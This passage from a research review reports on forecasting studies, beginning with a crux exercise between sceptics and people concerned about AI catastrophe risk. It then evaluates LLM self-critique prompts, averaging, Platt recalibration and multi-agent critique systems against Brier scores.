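A yes would push the two forecasters further apart, and a no would bring them closer because Yael would worry less. Using a compromise probability of 22% for a yes, the researchers expect the answer to remove about 5% of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point. But that figure depends on the compromise. Under Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a coherent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to fall. The question narrows the gap only to the extent that she is wrong about how likely a yes is.

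A low forecast also limits how much a forecaster can expect any crux to change it. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think they are more than 10% likely to later put it above 1%. The sceptics' small expected revisions therefore follow partly from their low starting forecasts and are not necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

Other cruxes revealed more about whom people trusted. The concerned group's most informative question for the years to 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. A yes would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

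Some popular topics of argument were not cruxes. Whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group. Growth above 15% worldwide in some year before 2070 did matter to most participants, but they disagreed about the direction. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. People who argue only about whether rapid growth will come could miss this disagreement.

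### Assumptions found, or positions defended

On a favourable reading, the exchange identified the disagreement but did not resolve it. Much of it concerned timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave similar probabilities for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned group). But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries.

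The two groups also assumed opposite default outcomes. The sceptics tended to think that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while the concerned group tended to think it would survive only if many things went right. Suppose there are four independent safeguards, each with a 30% chance of failing. If extinction requires all four to fail, the risk is 0.8%. If one failure is enough, the risk is 76%. Two people can therefore agree on how likely each safeguard is to fail and still give very different forecasts, and an objection to any one of those estimates would not resolve their disagreement.

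Evidence also suggests that people were defending positions they already held. When the sceptics summarised the concerned group's best arguments, they left out one of its main ones, about how much would have to go right. Each group gave most weight to the opinions of people like its own members. The reasons people gave in advance did not always match what later changed their forecasts. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned participants often did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI that spring.

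The stated cruxes were also unstable. Participants forecast the risk of a later catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put that risk at 37%. When the researchers asked for about an hour's work on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's original forecast. One participant said 90% and another 6%. Answers that change this much with a little more thought are poor evidence of the reasons behind a forecast.

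Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about what the deadlock meant. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned group may have made long theoretical arguments because of its position rather than a general taste for theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records counts strongly against the group's argument. That reply would be more convincing if those records covered similar questions, but most evidence about forecasting skill concerns events within two years, and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress over three years.

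The exchange made some assumptions explicit, particularly about timing and defaults. But the data don't distinguish people who weighed the objections and found them weak from people who only looked for answers to them, since both groups would understand the other side and keep their forecasts.

Convergence would not have shown better calibration either. If both groups had ended at 5%, they might have found the right answer, or the more confident group might have persisted until the other gave in. The questions about 2100 have not resolved, and even when they do, one outcome could not establish calibration. The cruxes allow an earlier test, since most of them resolve by 2030. Participants have already recorded what they would believe if a crux resolved yes, which implies what they should believe if it resolved no. If their forecasts then move as they said they would, the cruxes were real reasons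 for their views.

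## Self-critique by a single model, compared with averaging and recalibration

The easiest way to give an AI forecaster a critic is to have it critique itself, which only requires adding a sentence that tells the model to look for mistakes before it settles on a probability. Unlike an adversarial collaboration, self-critique involves no sincere disagreement. It also has to work better than two other easy methods, averaging several answers to the same question and correcting the probabilities statistically.

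### Thirty-eight prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested self-critique and 36 other changes to a prompt that only asked for a probability. They asked four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The models had no training data from after July 2024 and could not search for news.

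The self-critique prompt told the model to explain its reasoning, "review your response to identify any potential errors or omissions", and correct any mistakes before giving a final answer. The table compares this prompt with related ones. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement on the bare prompt, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Average distance from 50%, in points | Change in Brier score |
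|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | A probability | 13.4 | |
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Base rate first | How often similar events happened, then an adjustment | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Pros and cons | Reasons why the event is likely or unlikely | 15.2 | −0.009 |
| Premortem | An explanation, from a year ahead, of a yes and of a no | 15.4 | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | Reasoning, then a review for errors | 16.5 | −0.004 |
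| Simulated debate | A three-turn debate, then an analysis of it | 13.9 | −0.003 |
| Overconfidence warning | Caution about overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Bayesian reasoning | A prior, then an update for each piece of information | 19.9 | +0.030* |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Five candidate answers, then "the most promising" | 17.5 | +0.033* |

None of the critical prompts reliably improved the forecasts. Judging by the standard errors, the self-critique prompt's true effect was probably between an improvement of about 0.014 and a worsening of 0.007, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Three prompts showed significant gains in a simpler analysis that ignored the repetition of questions and models, but none of the three asked for objections. One asked for a base rate, one for how many of 100 similar cases would end in yes, and one for a general principle to reason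 from.

The bare prompt is also too weak a baseline, because the self-critique prompt includes instructions for step-by-step reasoning as well as a review. The chain-of-thought prompt, which includes only the reasoning instructions, scored 0.007 better than self-critique. That difference is within the noise, and there is no evidence here that the review helped.

Most of the prompts made forecasts bolder, meaning further from 50%. A forecast at a distance d from 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 + d² − d if it is on the right side and 0.25 + d² + d if it is on the wrong side. Bolder forecasts always increase d², so they improve the score only if they move towards the truth often enough. The means and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply that the Bayesian prompt raised the average d² by about 0.027. Its Brier score worsened by 0.030, so the extra boldness contained practically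 no information. Chain of thought raised d² by 0.017 and still improved the score. Self-critique raised d² by 0.018 and improved the score only slightly.

In a second study, the team added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts on the same questions. One prompt came close to a full cycle of forecast, criticism and revision. The model had to give reasons for no and for yes, state an initial probability, check whether it was too confident or not confident enough, and then give a final answer. This prompt scored 0.004 worse than the bare prompt, a difference that was not significant. Chain of thought and base rates had each seemed to improve scores by 0.011, but combining them made no difference, so the earlier gains may have been luck. Superforecasters wrote another prompt, in which they asked the model to think of related statements and say how each would change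 the odds if true, similar to the search for cruxes in the dispute about AI risk. That prompt made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023.

These models are now several generations old, and without news they had little to criticise. For example, a hidden assumption is hard to find in a forecast of whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher in a week. Schoenegger and colleagues also reported only Brier scores, so a prompt could have improved calibration while reducing resolution, without this being visible in the scores.

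Later evidence comes from Wilson, who describes an automated search that compared 100 prompts with the standard prompt for Metaculus's bots. To get results quickly, the search scored each prompt as if the Metaculus community's forecast were the true probability. According to Metaculus, the winning prompt for GPT-4.1 beat the standard one by that measure but did worse in the live tournament of autumn 2025, averaging 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the standard prompt. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles again did badly, although the sample was small.

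### Reasons for both sides, and lessons from past mistakes

Asking a model for reasons can change its probabilities, whatever those reasons are. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. With a bare prompt, the model had a Brier score of 0.122. The score worsened to 0.155 when the model first had to consider what made the event more or less likely.

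In a further test, Pratt and colleagues found that writing a rationale raised the model's probabilities. Their figures imply that only about a quarter of the events happened, and the bare prompt's average forecast was already 25%, so raising the forecasts was bound to make them less accurate. When they gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the gap between the two prompts shrank from 0.033 to 0.020. People also give an event a higher probability after explaining it, so forecasts that follow a rationale may need correcting for this reason alone.

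PaLM 2's forecasts were also inconsistent. When the researchers reworded each event as its opposite, the model's probabilities for the event and its opposite added up to 86% on average, rather than 100%. A good critic would object to that, but a few lines of code can also detect the inconsistency and average the two estimates of the event's probability.

A model might criticise itself better if it knew how its earlier forecasts had turned out. Kacholia (2025) tested this with nine models in a University of Georgia master's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting*. Each model forecast 87 questions that had already resolved, in batches of five or ten, using news from before each question opened. After each batch, it received its rationales, the outcomes, its Brier score and an account of what had happened. It then wrote a critique of its reasoning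 and revised its forecasting prompt.

Kacholia compared each model's first and last prompts on 49 other questions, averaging five forecasts per question for each prompt. No model improved significantly. The last prompt scored worse in 13 of 17 comparisons and better in three, but the comparisons are not independent because they all used the same questions. GPT-4o-mini's score got significantly worse, by 0.061 with batches of five and 0.041 with batches of ten. After self-criticism, its probabilities were 9 and 6 points higher on average, respectively, whether or not the events happened. The prompts also grew by about 8% with each revision.

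The design is sound, but it tests whether a model can turn past mistakes into general advice, which is different from criticising a live forecast. The batches were also too small to reveal miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% ten times will often see anything from five to nine of the events happen. Kacholia's models also never received a comparison of their stated probabilities with actual frequencies. In a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, people who forecast college football became better calibrated when they saw that comparison, but not when they learned only the outcomes.

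### Reflection that leads to an action

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, tried to find out which part of self-reflection matters. They gave Llama 3.3 70B data on conflicts in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, including 60 days of conflict statistics and the predictions of two statistical models. The model had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 65 of 310 cases.

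In some versions, the model reflected freely or answered diagnostic questions, such as how recent its evidence was and what the best counterargument would be. In the most elaborate version, it also identified the main type of uncertainty and followed an instruction for that type. For instance, if sources conflicted, it had to compare them one by one. The model could not look anything up.

Nemkova and Indukuri scored the yes-or-no predictions with F1, which combines the share of escalations that the model predicted with the share of its escalation predictions that were right. In the table, the last column is calculated from the other two, and the bottom row is a calculation for comparison.

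| Version | F1 | Escalations predicted | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 0.278 | 38.5% | 22% |
| Free reflection | 0.297 | 50.8% | 21% |
| Diagnostic questions | 0.296 | 50.8% | 21% |
| Questions and named types of uncertainty | 0.304 | 50.8% | 22% |
| Follow-up action chosen at random | 0.338 | 58.5% | 24% |
| Follow-up action matched to the uncertainty | 0.379 | 67.7% | 26% |
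| Predicting escalation every time | 0.347 | 100% | 21% |

The diagnostic questions added nothing to free reflection, and the researchers conclude that reflection helps when it leads to a prescribed action. The order of the scores supports this conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The most elaborate version scored better than the one without reflection, but the difference was significant by one statistical test and not by another. With GPT-4o, random actions did slightly better than matched ones, and on 12 other countries generic reflection did slightly better than matched actions.

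A bigger problem is that when an event is rare, a forecaster can get a higher F1 score by raising more alarms. Predicting escalation every time would have beaten every version but one. Free reflection made the model raise more alarms, but only 21% of them were right, which is how often escalation happened overall.

We can learn little about calibration from these results, because Nemkova and Indukuri recalibrated the model's confidence before calculating Brier scores, which removes most differences in calibration between versions. Every version scored 0.165 or 0.166, and a constant forecast of 21% would also have scored 0.166, so the model's confidence contained almost no information in any version. The researchers did find that generic reflection lowered confidence by nearly the same amount on correct alarms as on correct all-clears. Koriat's participants also lost confidence indiscriminately.

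There is better evidence for a system that can search for answers to its own questions. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that takes up to ten steps. At each step, the model states its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions, then decides what to look up next. One forecasting question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model stayed at 65% for several steps until it found that the site used static map images, which owners rarely update. It then lowered its forecast to 28%, and the name did not appear.

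Murphy tested the system on 400 past questions, with filters to keep out later news. Removing the running record of evidence and open questions, while keeping the same search tools, raised the Brier score from 0.052 to 0.065 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and from 0.146 to 0.175 on questions about data series. Both differences were significant. But the record also condenses what the model has read, so the benefit may come from better note-taking as well as self-questioning.

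### Averaging repeated forecasts

Models often give different probabilities when asked the same question again. On the WorldAtlas question, Murphy's five runs had a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging such forecasts brings a guaranteed gain. If p̄ is the average of K forecasts p_k, then for either outcome o:

(p̄ − o)² = (1/K) Σ (p_k − o)² − (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three runs give 20%, 30% and 70%, which average 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the individual forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.207 and the average has a squared error of 0.16. If it happens, the figures are 0.407 and 0.36. Averaging reduces the error by 0.047 in both cases, whereas revising a forecast after criticism isn't guaranteed to reduce it.

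The propose-evaluate-select prompt loses this advantage because it has the model produce five answers and keep only one. But a critic might remove an error that all the runs share, which averaging can't do.

In Murphy's tests, averaging five runs lowered the Brier score on market questions from about 0.061 to 0.052, and averaging three gave most of that gain. The improvement on data series was smaller. The AIA Forecaster, another AI system, uses a language model to reconcile the forecasts from several runs, but Murphy found that this kind of reconciliation did worse than a simple mean.

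Researchers have also compared self-critique with averaging on other tasks. Kacholia cites a 2024 analysis by Huang and others of models that correct their own answers to reasoning problems. Huang and others found that earlier gains had depended on using the right answers to guide the corrections. Without the right answers, the gains disappeared, and self-correction did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

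Developers of forecasting bots have largely adopted averaging. Metaculus runs its own bots five times on each question and submits the combined forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers who entered bots in the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom won prizes. Metaculus reports that 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, while 38% capped extreme probabilities. Winners made about 28 model calls per question and the others about seven. Developers usually divided these calls among research, forecasting, critique and aggregation.

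A survey like this can't separate the effect of the critiques from that of the extra research and forecasts. One winner reported that the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical, and that giving it several personalities had been a mistake. Metaculus tried several personalities in two small tests and found little or no improvement.

### Recalibration

If a model is overconfident every time it answers, averaging its answers leaves most of the overconfidence in place. Platt scaling, the usual remedy, fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and applies it to new forecasts. A common form works with log odds:

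ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the model's probability, q is the corrected one, and a and b are estimated from the past results. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, and if it is above 1, they move away from it. A negative b lowers every forecast.

If a = 0.5 and b = 0, recalibration halves the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A 90% forecast, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. In the same way, 99% becomes 91%, and 50% stays the same. If past results also show that the model's forecasts are too high on average, b might be −0.41, which multiplies the odds by two thirds. The 90% forecast then becomes 2 to 1, or 67%, and 50% becomes 40%.

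Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in its tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were highly significant. The gain on yes-or-no questions is four times the estimated gain from the self-critique prompt, although the bots and questions were different.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared averaging and recalibration on the same forecasts. They used 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, and fitted the corrections on earlier questions. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that didn't.

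| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 72% |
| Average of three | 0.143 | 0.100 | 74% |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 72% |
| Learned calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.158 | 0.111 | 66% |
| Average of ten | 0.143 | 0.097 | 70% |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 66% |
| Learned calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 69% |

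Platt scaling cut Claude's calibration error by two thirds but left its ranking unchanged, because it moves every 90% forecast to the same new number. Averaging did the opposite, improving the ranking and barely affecting calibration. The two methods therefore complement each other, and a critic worth paying for would have to improve on both together. There is plenty of room for that in resolution. On the same questions the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.061, although its calibration error, 0.055, was worse than that of the recalibrated Claude. (The comparison favours the crowd, since its average includes market prices from later in each question's life.)

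Applying one correction to all questions can make some forecasts worse when the questions come from different sources. If events from one source almost never happen and the model rightly gives them 2%, a curve fitted mainly on overconfident forecasts from other sources will raise that 2%. Murphy's hierarchical version of Platt scaling gives each source its own value of b, and keeps these values close together unless there is clear evidence that they differ. For a model without search that had received rough base rates, it lowered the Brier score on data series from about 0.23 to 0.19. Murphy writes that it beat ordinary Platt scaling in all settings, but for the complete system the two methods' overall scores were practically the same, and neither improved significantly on the uncorrected forecasts. A system that already searches well and averages five runs may have little miscalibration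 left to correct.

The learned calibrator in the table is a small language model that reads the question and the first forecast and gives a corrected probability. Dai and colleagues trained it on outcomes and on the forecasts of human crowds. Because it reads the question, it can adjust two forecasts of 90% differently, as a good critic should.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the calibrator benefits from reading the rationale, and found little effect. With the rationale, the Brier score for Claude went from 0.126 to 0.125 and the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.041. For Llama 3.3 70B, the Brier score went from 0.136 to 0.137 and the calibration error from 0.060 to 0.052. Either the rationales added little information to the question and the number, or the calibrator, with one billion parameters, was too weak to extract it.

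Another of their tests suggests that writing a rationale can make a model's forecasts more extreme. They had Llama reason about a question and then answer yes or no, and took the probability it assigned to the word "yes" as its forecast. The calibration error was 0.265, compared with 0.119 when the model stated its probability as a number. The researchers explain that the reasoning often strengthens the model's preference for one answer, which pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

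Recalibration depends on new questions resembling old ones. When Dai and colleagues applied their corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a different exchange, Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve instead of a fixed formula, did almost as badly. The learned calibrator still helped, with a calibration error of 0.059 and a Brier score of 0.228. Forecasters who face an unfamiliar kind of question, or have just switched to a new model, may have no suitable past results for fitting a correction. A critic can still question their assumptions, so it is most useful in these cases.

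## Models that read and criticise one another's forecasts

A model that reviews its own forecast is likely to miss what it missed the first time. A second model may notice the problem if it makes different mistakes or has read different documents, but it may also share the first model's error and make that model more confident in it. By the martingale argument, if copies of one model only count one another's answers, their forecasts don't improve on average, so any improvement has to come from differences between the models or from what they tell one another.

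### Recognising a bad forecast

A critic is useful only if it can tell bad forecasts from good ones before the outcome is known. Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Forecast Critic*, using plots of quantities over time, such as product sales, instead of event probabilities. Five models judged whether each forecast was reasonable given the past data. Half of the 500 forecasts in each test were sound, and the researchers had visibly distorted the rest by shifting them up or down, changing the trend, stretching or compressing the cycles, or adding spikes. With all four errors mixed, the best model had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for a human expert.

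The models easily noticed wrong trends but often missed cycles of the wrong length, which the human found easy to spot. In another test, the models received the dates of a past sales promotion and an upcoming one. They struggled most when sales had jumped during the past promotion but the forecast showed no jump for the next one. A critic looking for hidden assumptions must also notice what a forecast leaves out.

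Among 1,000 real sales forecasts, those that a model rejected as unreasonable had a median error 17% to 74% higher than those the same model accepted. But with identical instructions, Llama 4 Maverick rejected 2% of the forecasts and Claude 4.0 Opus nearly 40%, and every model accepted some very bad ones. In early trials, the models objected to the vast majority of forecasts until the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. An objection from such a critic is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is bad.

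### Three models and one round of comments

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested a peer exchange on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI bots. Three models each made a forecast and wrote a rationale. Each then read the other two forecasts and rationales, considered whether they contained convincing new arguments, reviewed its own reasoning and forecast again. The instructions allowed each model to keep its original number. The group's forecast was the median of the three both before and after the exchange, so the comparison tested whether the exchange improved on pooling alone.

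Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of these models. For each question, the researchers had Gemini condense comments from the Metaculus site into three pieces of background. Either every member of a group received all three pieces, or each received a different one. The table shows log loss.

| Models | Background | Before | After | Change | Standard deviation of the change | p-value |
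|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.237 | 0.18 |
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| Identical | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.308 | 0.72 |
| Identical | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.194 | 0.14 |

One of the four changes is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.017), but not after the simplest correction for multiple tests, which divides the threshold by the number of tests to give 0.0125. Without a correction, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result 19% of the time even if the exchange had no effect.

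The study was also too small to settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change at the 0.05 threshold, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / change)²

For a change of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.117, this gives about 270 questions, or about 380 at the corrected threshold. For a change of 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.237, it gives about 910. These numbers may be too low, because effects that reach significance in small studies are often overestimates.

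The difference between the two kinds of group is somewhat better supported. With shared background, groups of different models improved by 0.020 and groups of identical models got worse by 0.020. If we treat the two results as independent, the gap of 0.040 has a standard error of about 0.016, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. The gap fits the idea that copies of one model share their errors and so can do little to correct one another's forecasts. But most of the deterioration came from Gemini. Without Gemini's third of the questions, the groups of identical models with shared background would have got worse by less than 0.004.

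The identical groups also serve as a rough control for effort. They had the same second attempt and the same instruction to review their reasoning, but did not improve, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the gain in the mixed groups. Some of that gain could come from pooling, because the group's median moves closer to its mean when each model moves toward the mean. Suppose three models say 20%, 30% and 70%. The median is 30% and the mean is 40%. If each model moves halfway to the mean, without considering any argument, the new forecasts are 30%, 35% and 55%, and the median rises to 35%. The study had no group that saw only the other models' numbers, which would have shown how much of the gain came from pooling.

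Schneider and Schramm wanted to find out whether models benefit from pooling facts, but the background didn't significantly improve even the first forecasts, so the members had little of value to pool. One question was whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a particular week in June 2025. One piece of background gave a recent weekly figure, 247,000, and another mostly listed the states with the largest increases and decreases.

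The researchers also plotted how often events happened at each stated probability, and found no systematic difference between forecasts made before and after the exchange. But they could easily have missed a modest change in calibration. Even if 202 forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would contain about 20, and the observed frequency of events forecast at 80% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points.

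### Five ways to organise one model

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) measured calibration and resolution separately. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions that resolved after its training data ended. The agents could look up each market's description and price history but could not search the web.

In the simplest arrangement, three agents forecast independently and the system averaged their answers. In peer critique, three agents read one another's answers and revised their own, in two rounds. In forced consensus, the agents kept revising until their forecasts were within 5 points of one another, for at most three rounds. In a fourth arrangement, a planner divided the question among specialists. In a fifth, one agent did research, a second analysed it and a third made the forecast.

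| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis, forecast | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,000 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,000 |
| Planner and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,000 |
| Peer critique | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,000 |
| Forced consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,000 |

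Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted that peer critique would improve calibration and reduce resolution. Compared with independent averaging, it left calibration error unchanged and lowered resolution, while using more than twice as much text. The agents seem to have talked one another out of differences that carried information. On a question about whether the price of US crude oil would hit a low of $100 in April, the market said 59% and the independent agents averaged 58%. Peer critique ended at 12%, and the event happened. (This was one of the three questions on which the arrangements disagreed most, so it is an extreme case.)

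None of the differences in Brier score was significant in the researchers' paired tests. They estimated that detecting a difference between peer critique and independent averaging, after correcting for the number of comparisons, would take around 2,000 questions or more.

The calibration figures are even less certain. In a group of n forecasts at probability p, chance alone creates an expected squared gap of p(1 − p)/n between the forecast and the observed frequency. With ten groups of ten forecasts, and p(1 − p) averaging about 0.15, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of about 0.015. The figures in the table, from 0.013 to 0.026, are hardly distinguishable from what chance would produce.

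All the agents could see the market price, which by itself scored 0.152, better than any of the arrangements. Agents that start from a good price and can't look anything up are more likely to lose accuracy by arguing than to gain it. The experiment is a fair test of criticism without new evidence, but it gives little evidence about critics who can check facts.

### Giving each model different documents

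The InfoDelphi system, which Li, Tao and colleagues built to test their argument about correlated errors, makes sure that agents have something to tell one another. It works as follows:

1. The system collects up to 30 short excerpts from web pages for each question and ranks them by how well their words match it.
2. All three agents receive the top half. The system deals out the rest in turn, so with 30 excerpts each agent reads 15 common ones and 5 of its own.
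3. Each agent gives a probability and a rationale.
4. Each agent sees the others' probabilities and excerpts from their rationales, is asked whether it agrees, and forecasts again.
5. The system averages the final forecasts in log odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%.

The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 375 questions from Polymarket. The table compares InfoDelphi with other methods and with versions that lack one of its features.

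| Method | Brier score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| One answer, all documents | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Average of five answers, all documents | 0.221 | 69.6% |
| Ordinary exchange: three agents, all documents, simple mean | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| InfoDelphi | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| InfoDelphi without the second round | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| InfoDelphi without rationales, only probabilities | 0.211 | 70.4% |
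| InfoDelphi with all documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| InfoDelphi with a simple mean | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| InfoDelphi with a third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Li, Tao and colleagues conclude that private evidence and rationales are both essential, but the case for rationales is stronger. Over three runs with the same model, InfoDelphi averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so 0.178 was a lucky run. Sharing all the documents gave 0.193, which is not clearly different from 0.189. The second round seemed to help, since forecasts without it averaged 0.208. The second round also helped DeepSeek-V3.2, which improved from 0.184 to 0.163, but hardly helped Llama 4 Scout (0.209 to 0.204).

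Much of InfoDelphi's lead over the ordinary exchange comes from the way it averages forecasts. Suppose three agents forecast 90%, 60% and 40%. A simple mean gives 63%, but InfoDelphi's weights give 83% because the boldest forecast counts most. Adding these weights to the ordinary exchange, with all documents shared, improves its score from 0.202 to 0.193. Dividing the documents while keeping the simple mean improves it only to 0.196. Any group of forecasters could use the weights without discussing their forecasts. The weights worked here because bolder forecasts were more reliable. The boldest quarter of predictions were right 95% of the time, compared with 63% for the most cautious quarter.

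#### Answers among the evidence

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an admissible forecast as one that uses only information available before the time of the forecast. Feature leakage occurs when later information gets into the evidence. InfoDelphi's researchers used only documents dated before the market resolved, but they set no earlier forecast date. A market can resolve days after the answer becomes public, so the documents may contain it.

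The published examples show that the agents sometimes had information from during or after the events they were forecasting. One question asked whether buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to a public sale by the cryptocurrency project MegaETH. One agent said 86%, citing reports of huge demand. The other two said 12% and 3%, because they had seen a total of $1.39 billion on the sale's page. One of them also cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had "resolved No". After reading these rationales, the first agent lowered its forecast to 11%. For a question about whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $4,600 in a certain week, the agents had price reports from that same week.

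All the methods had the same documents, so leakage doesn't obviously favour InfoDelphi, but it does change what the test measures. When agents share a fact that settles the question, they are finding out what has happened more than forecasting what will. A single agent with all the MegaETH documents said 95%, apparently because it gave too little weight to the one figure that mattered. Dividing the reading among three agents can help with that, but no such figure exists when the event hasn't happened yet. Li, Tao and colleagues don't report how many of the 375 questions are affected by leakage.

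In two other examples, the agents shared an assumption. One question was whether Google would release its model Gemini 3.0 on November 28. All three agents gave a probability of 93% or more because the model had come out on November 18, treating "on" as "by". After the exchange, all three gave 3%. The researchers attribute the change to the rationales, though rereading the question alone might also have corrected the error.

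On the question "Israel strikes Iran by November 30?", all three agents forecast 98% because of the strikes in June 2025. Reading one another's rationales made them more confident, and their combined forecast was 99.6%. The market resolved no, presumably because the June strikes did not count, a possibility none of the agents addressed. The exchange raised the log loss from 3.9 to 5.5.

#### What the scores leave out

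Li, Tao and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration but report no measure of calibration alone. Their figures suggest overconfidence. A single agent was right more often with documents than without them, but its Brier score was worse, as happens when a forecaster becomes too sure of its wrong answers. Individual agents' forecasts averaged 36 percentage points from 50%, or 86% confidence in the outcome they considered more likely. The agents' combined answers were right 74% to 78% of the time, and individual agents probably didn't do much better. The published results don't show whether the exchange reduced this overconfidence.

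They also leave open what the rationales contributed. A rationale can pass on a fact or point out a flaw in someone's reasoning, and removing rationales removes both. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that sharing facts can improve answers even when no agent criticises another. In one artificial task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered, another knew a product's specifications, and the pair had to decide whether the two matched. When the agents shared only their probabilities, the combined answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. When they shared the specifications, it was right in all 60. In a different task, where three agents had independent sensor readings about the same machine, sharing probabilities was enough, as it was for Anna and Ben.

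### Searching for facts that settle a disagreement

A critic can also help by asking for the right fact. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a table of up to 64 entries and the other needed one of them. When messages had to be short and the first agent didn't know which entry to send, the pair answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the second agent asked first, they answered all 100. (A more compact way of writing the table removed the advantage.)

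*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that applies this idea to real forecasts. Ten agents search for news and forecast independently. A supervisor, another copy of the model, reads their reasoning and identifies where they disagree, for example about how often similar events have happened. It then searches for facts that could settle the disagreement, makes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement. The system uses the new forecast if that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the average of the ten.

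The researchers tested several versions on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
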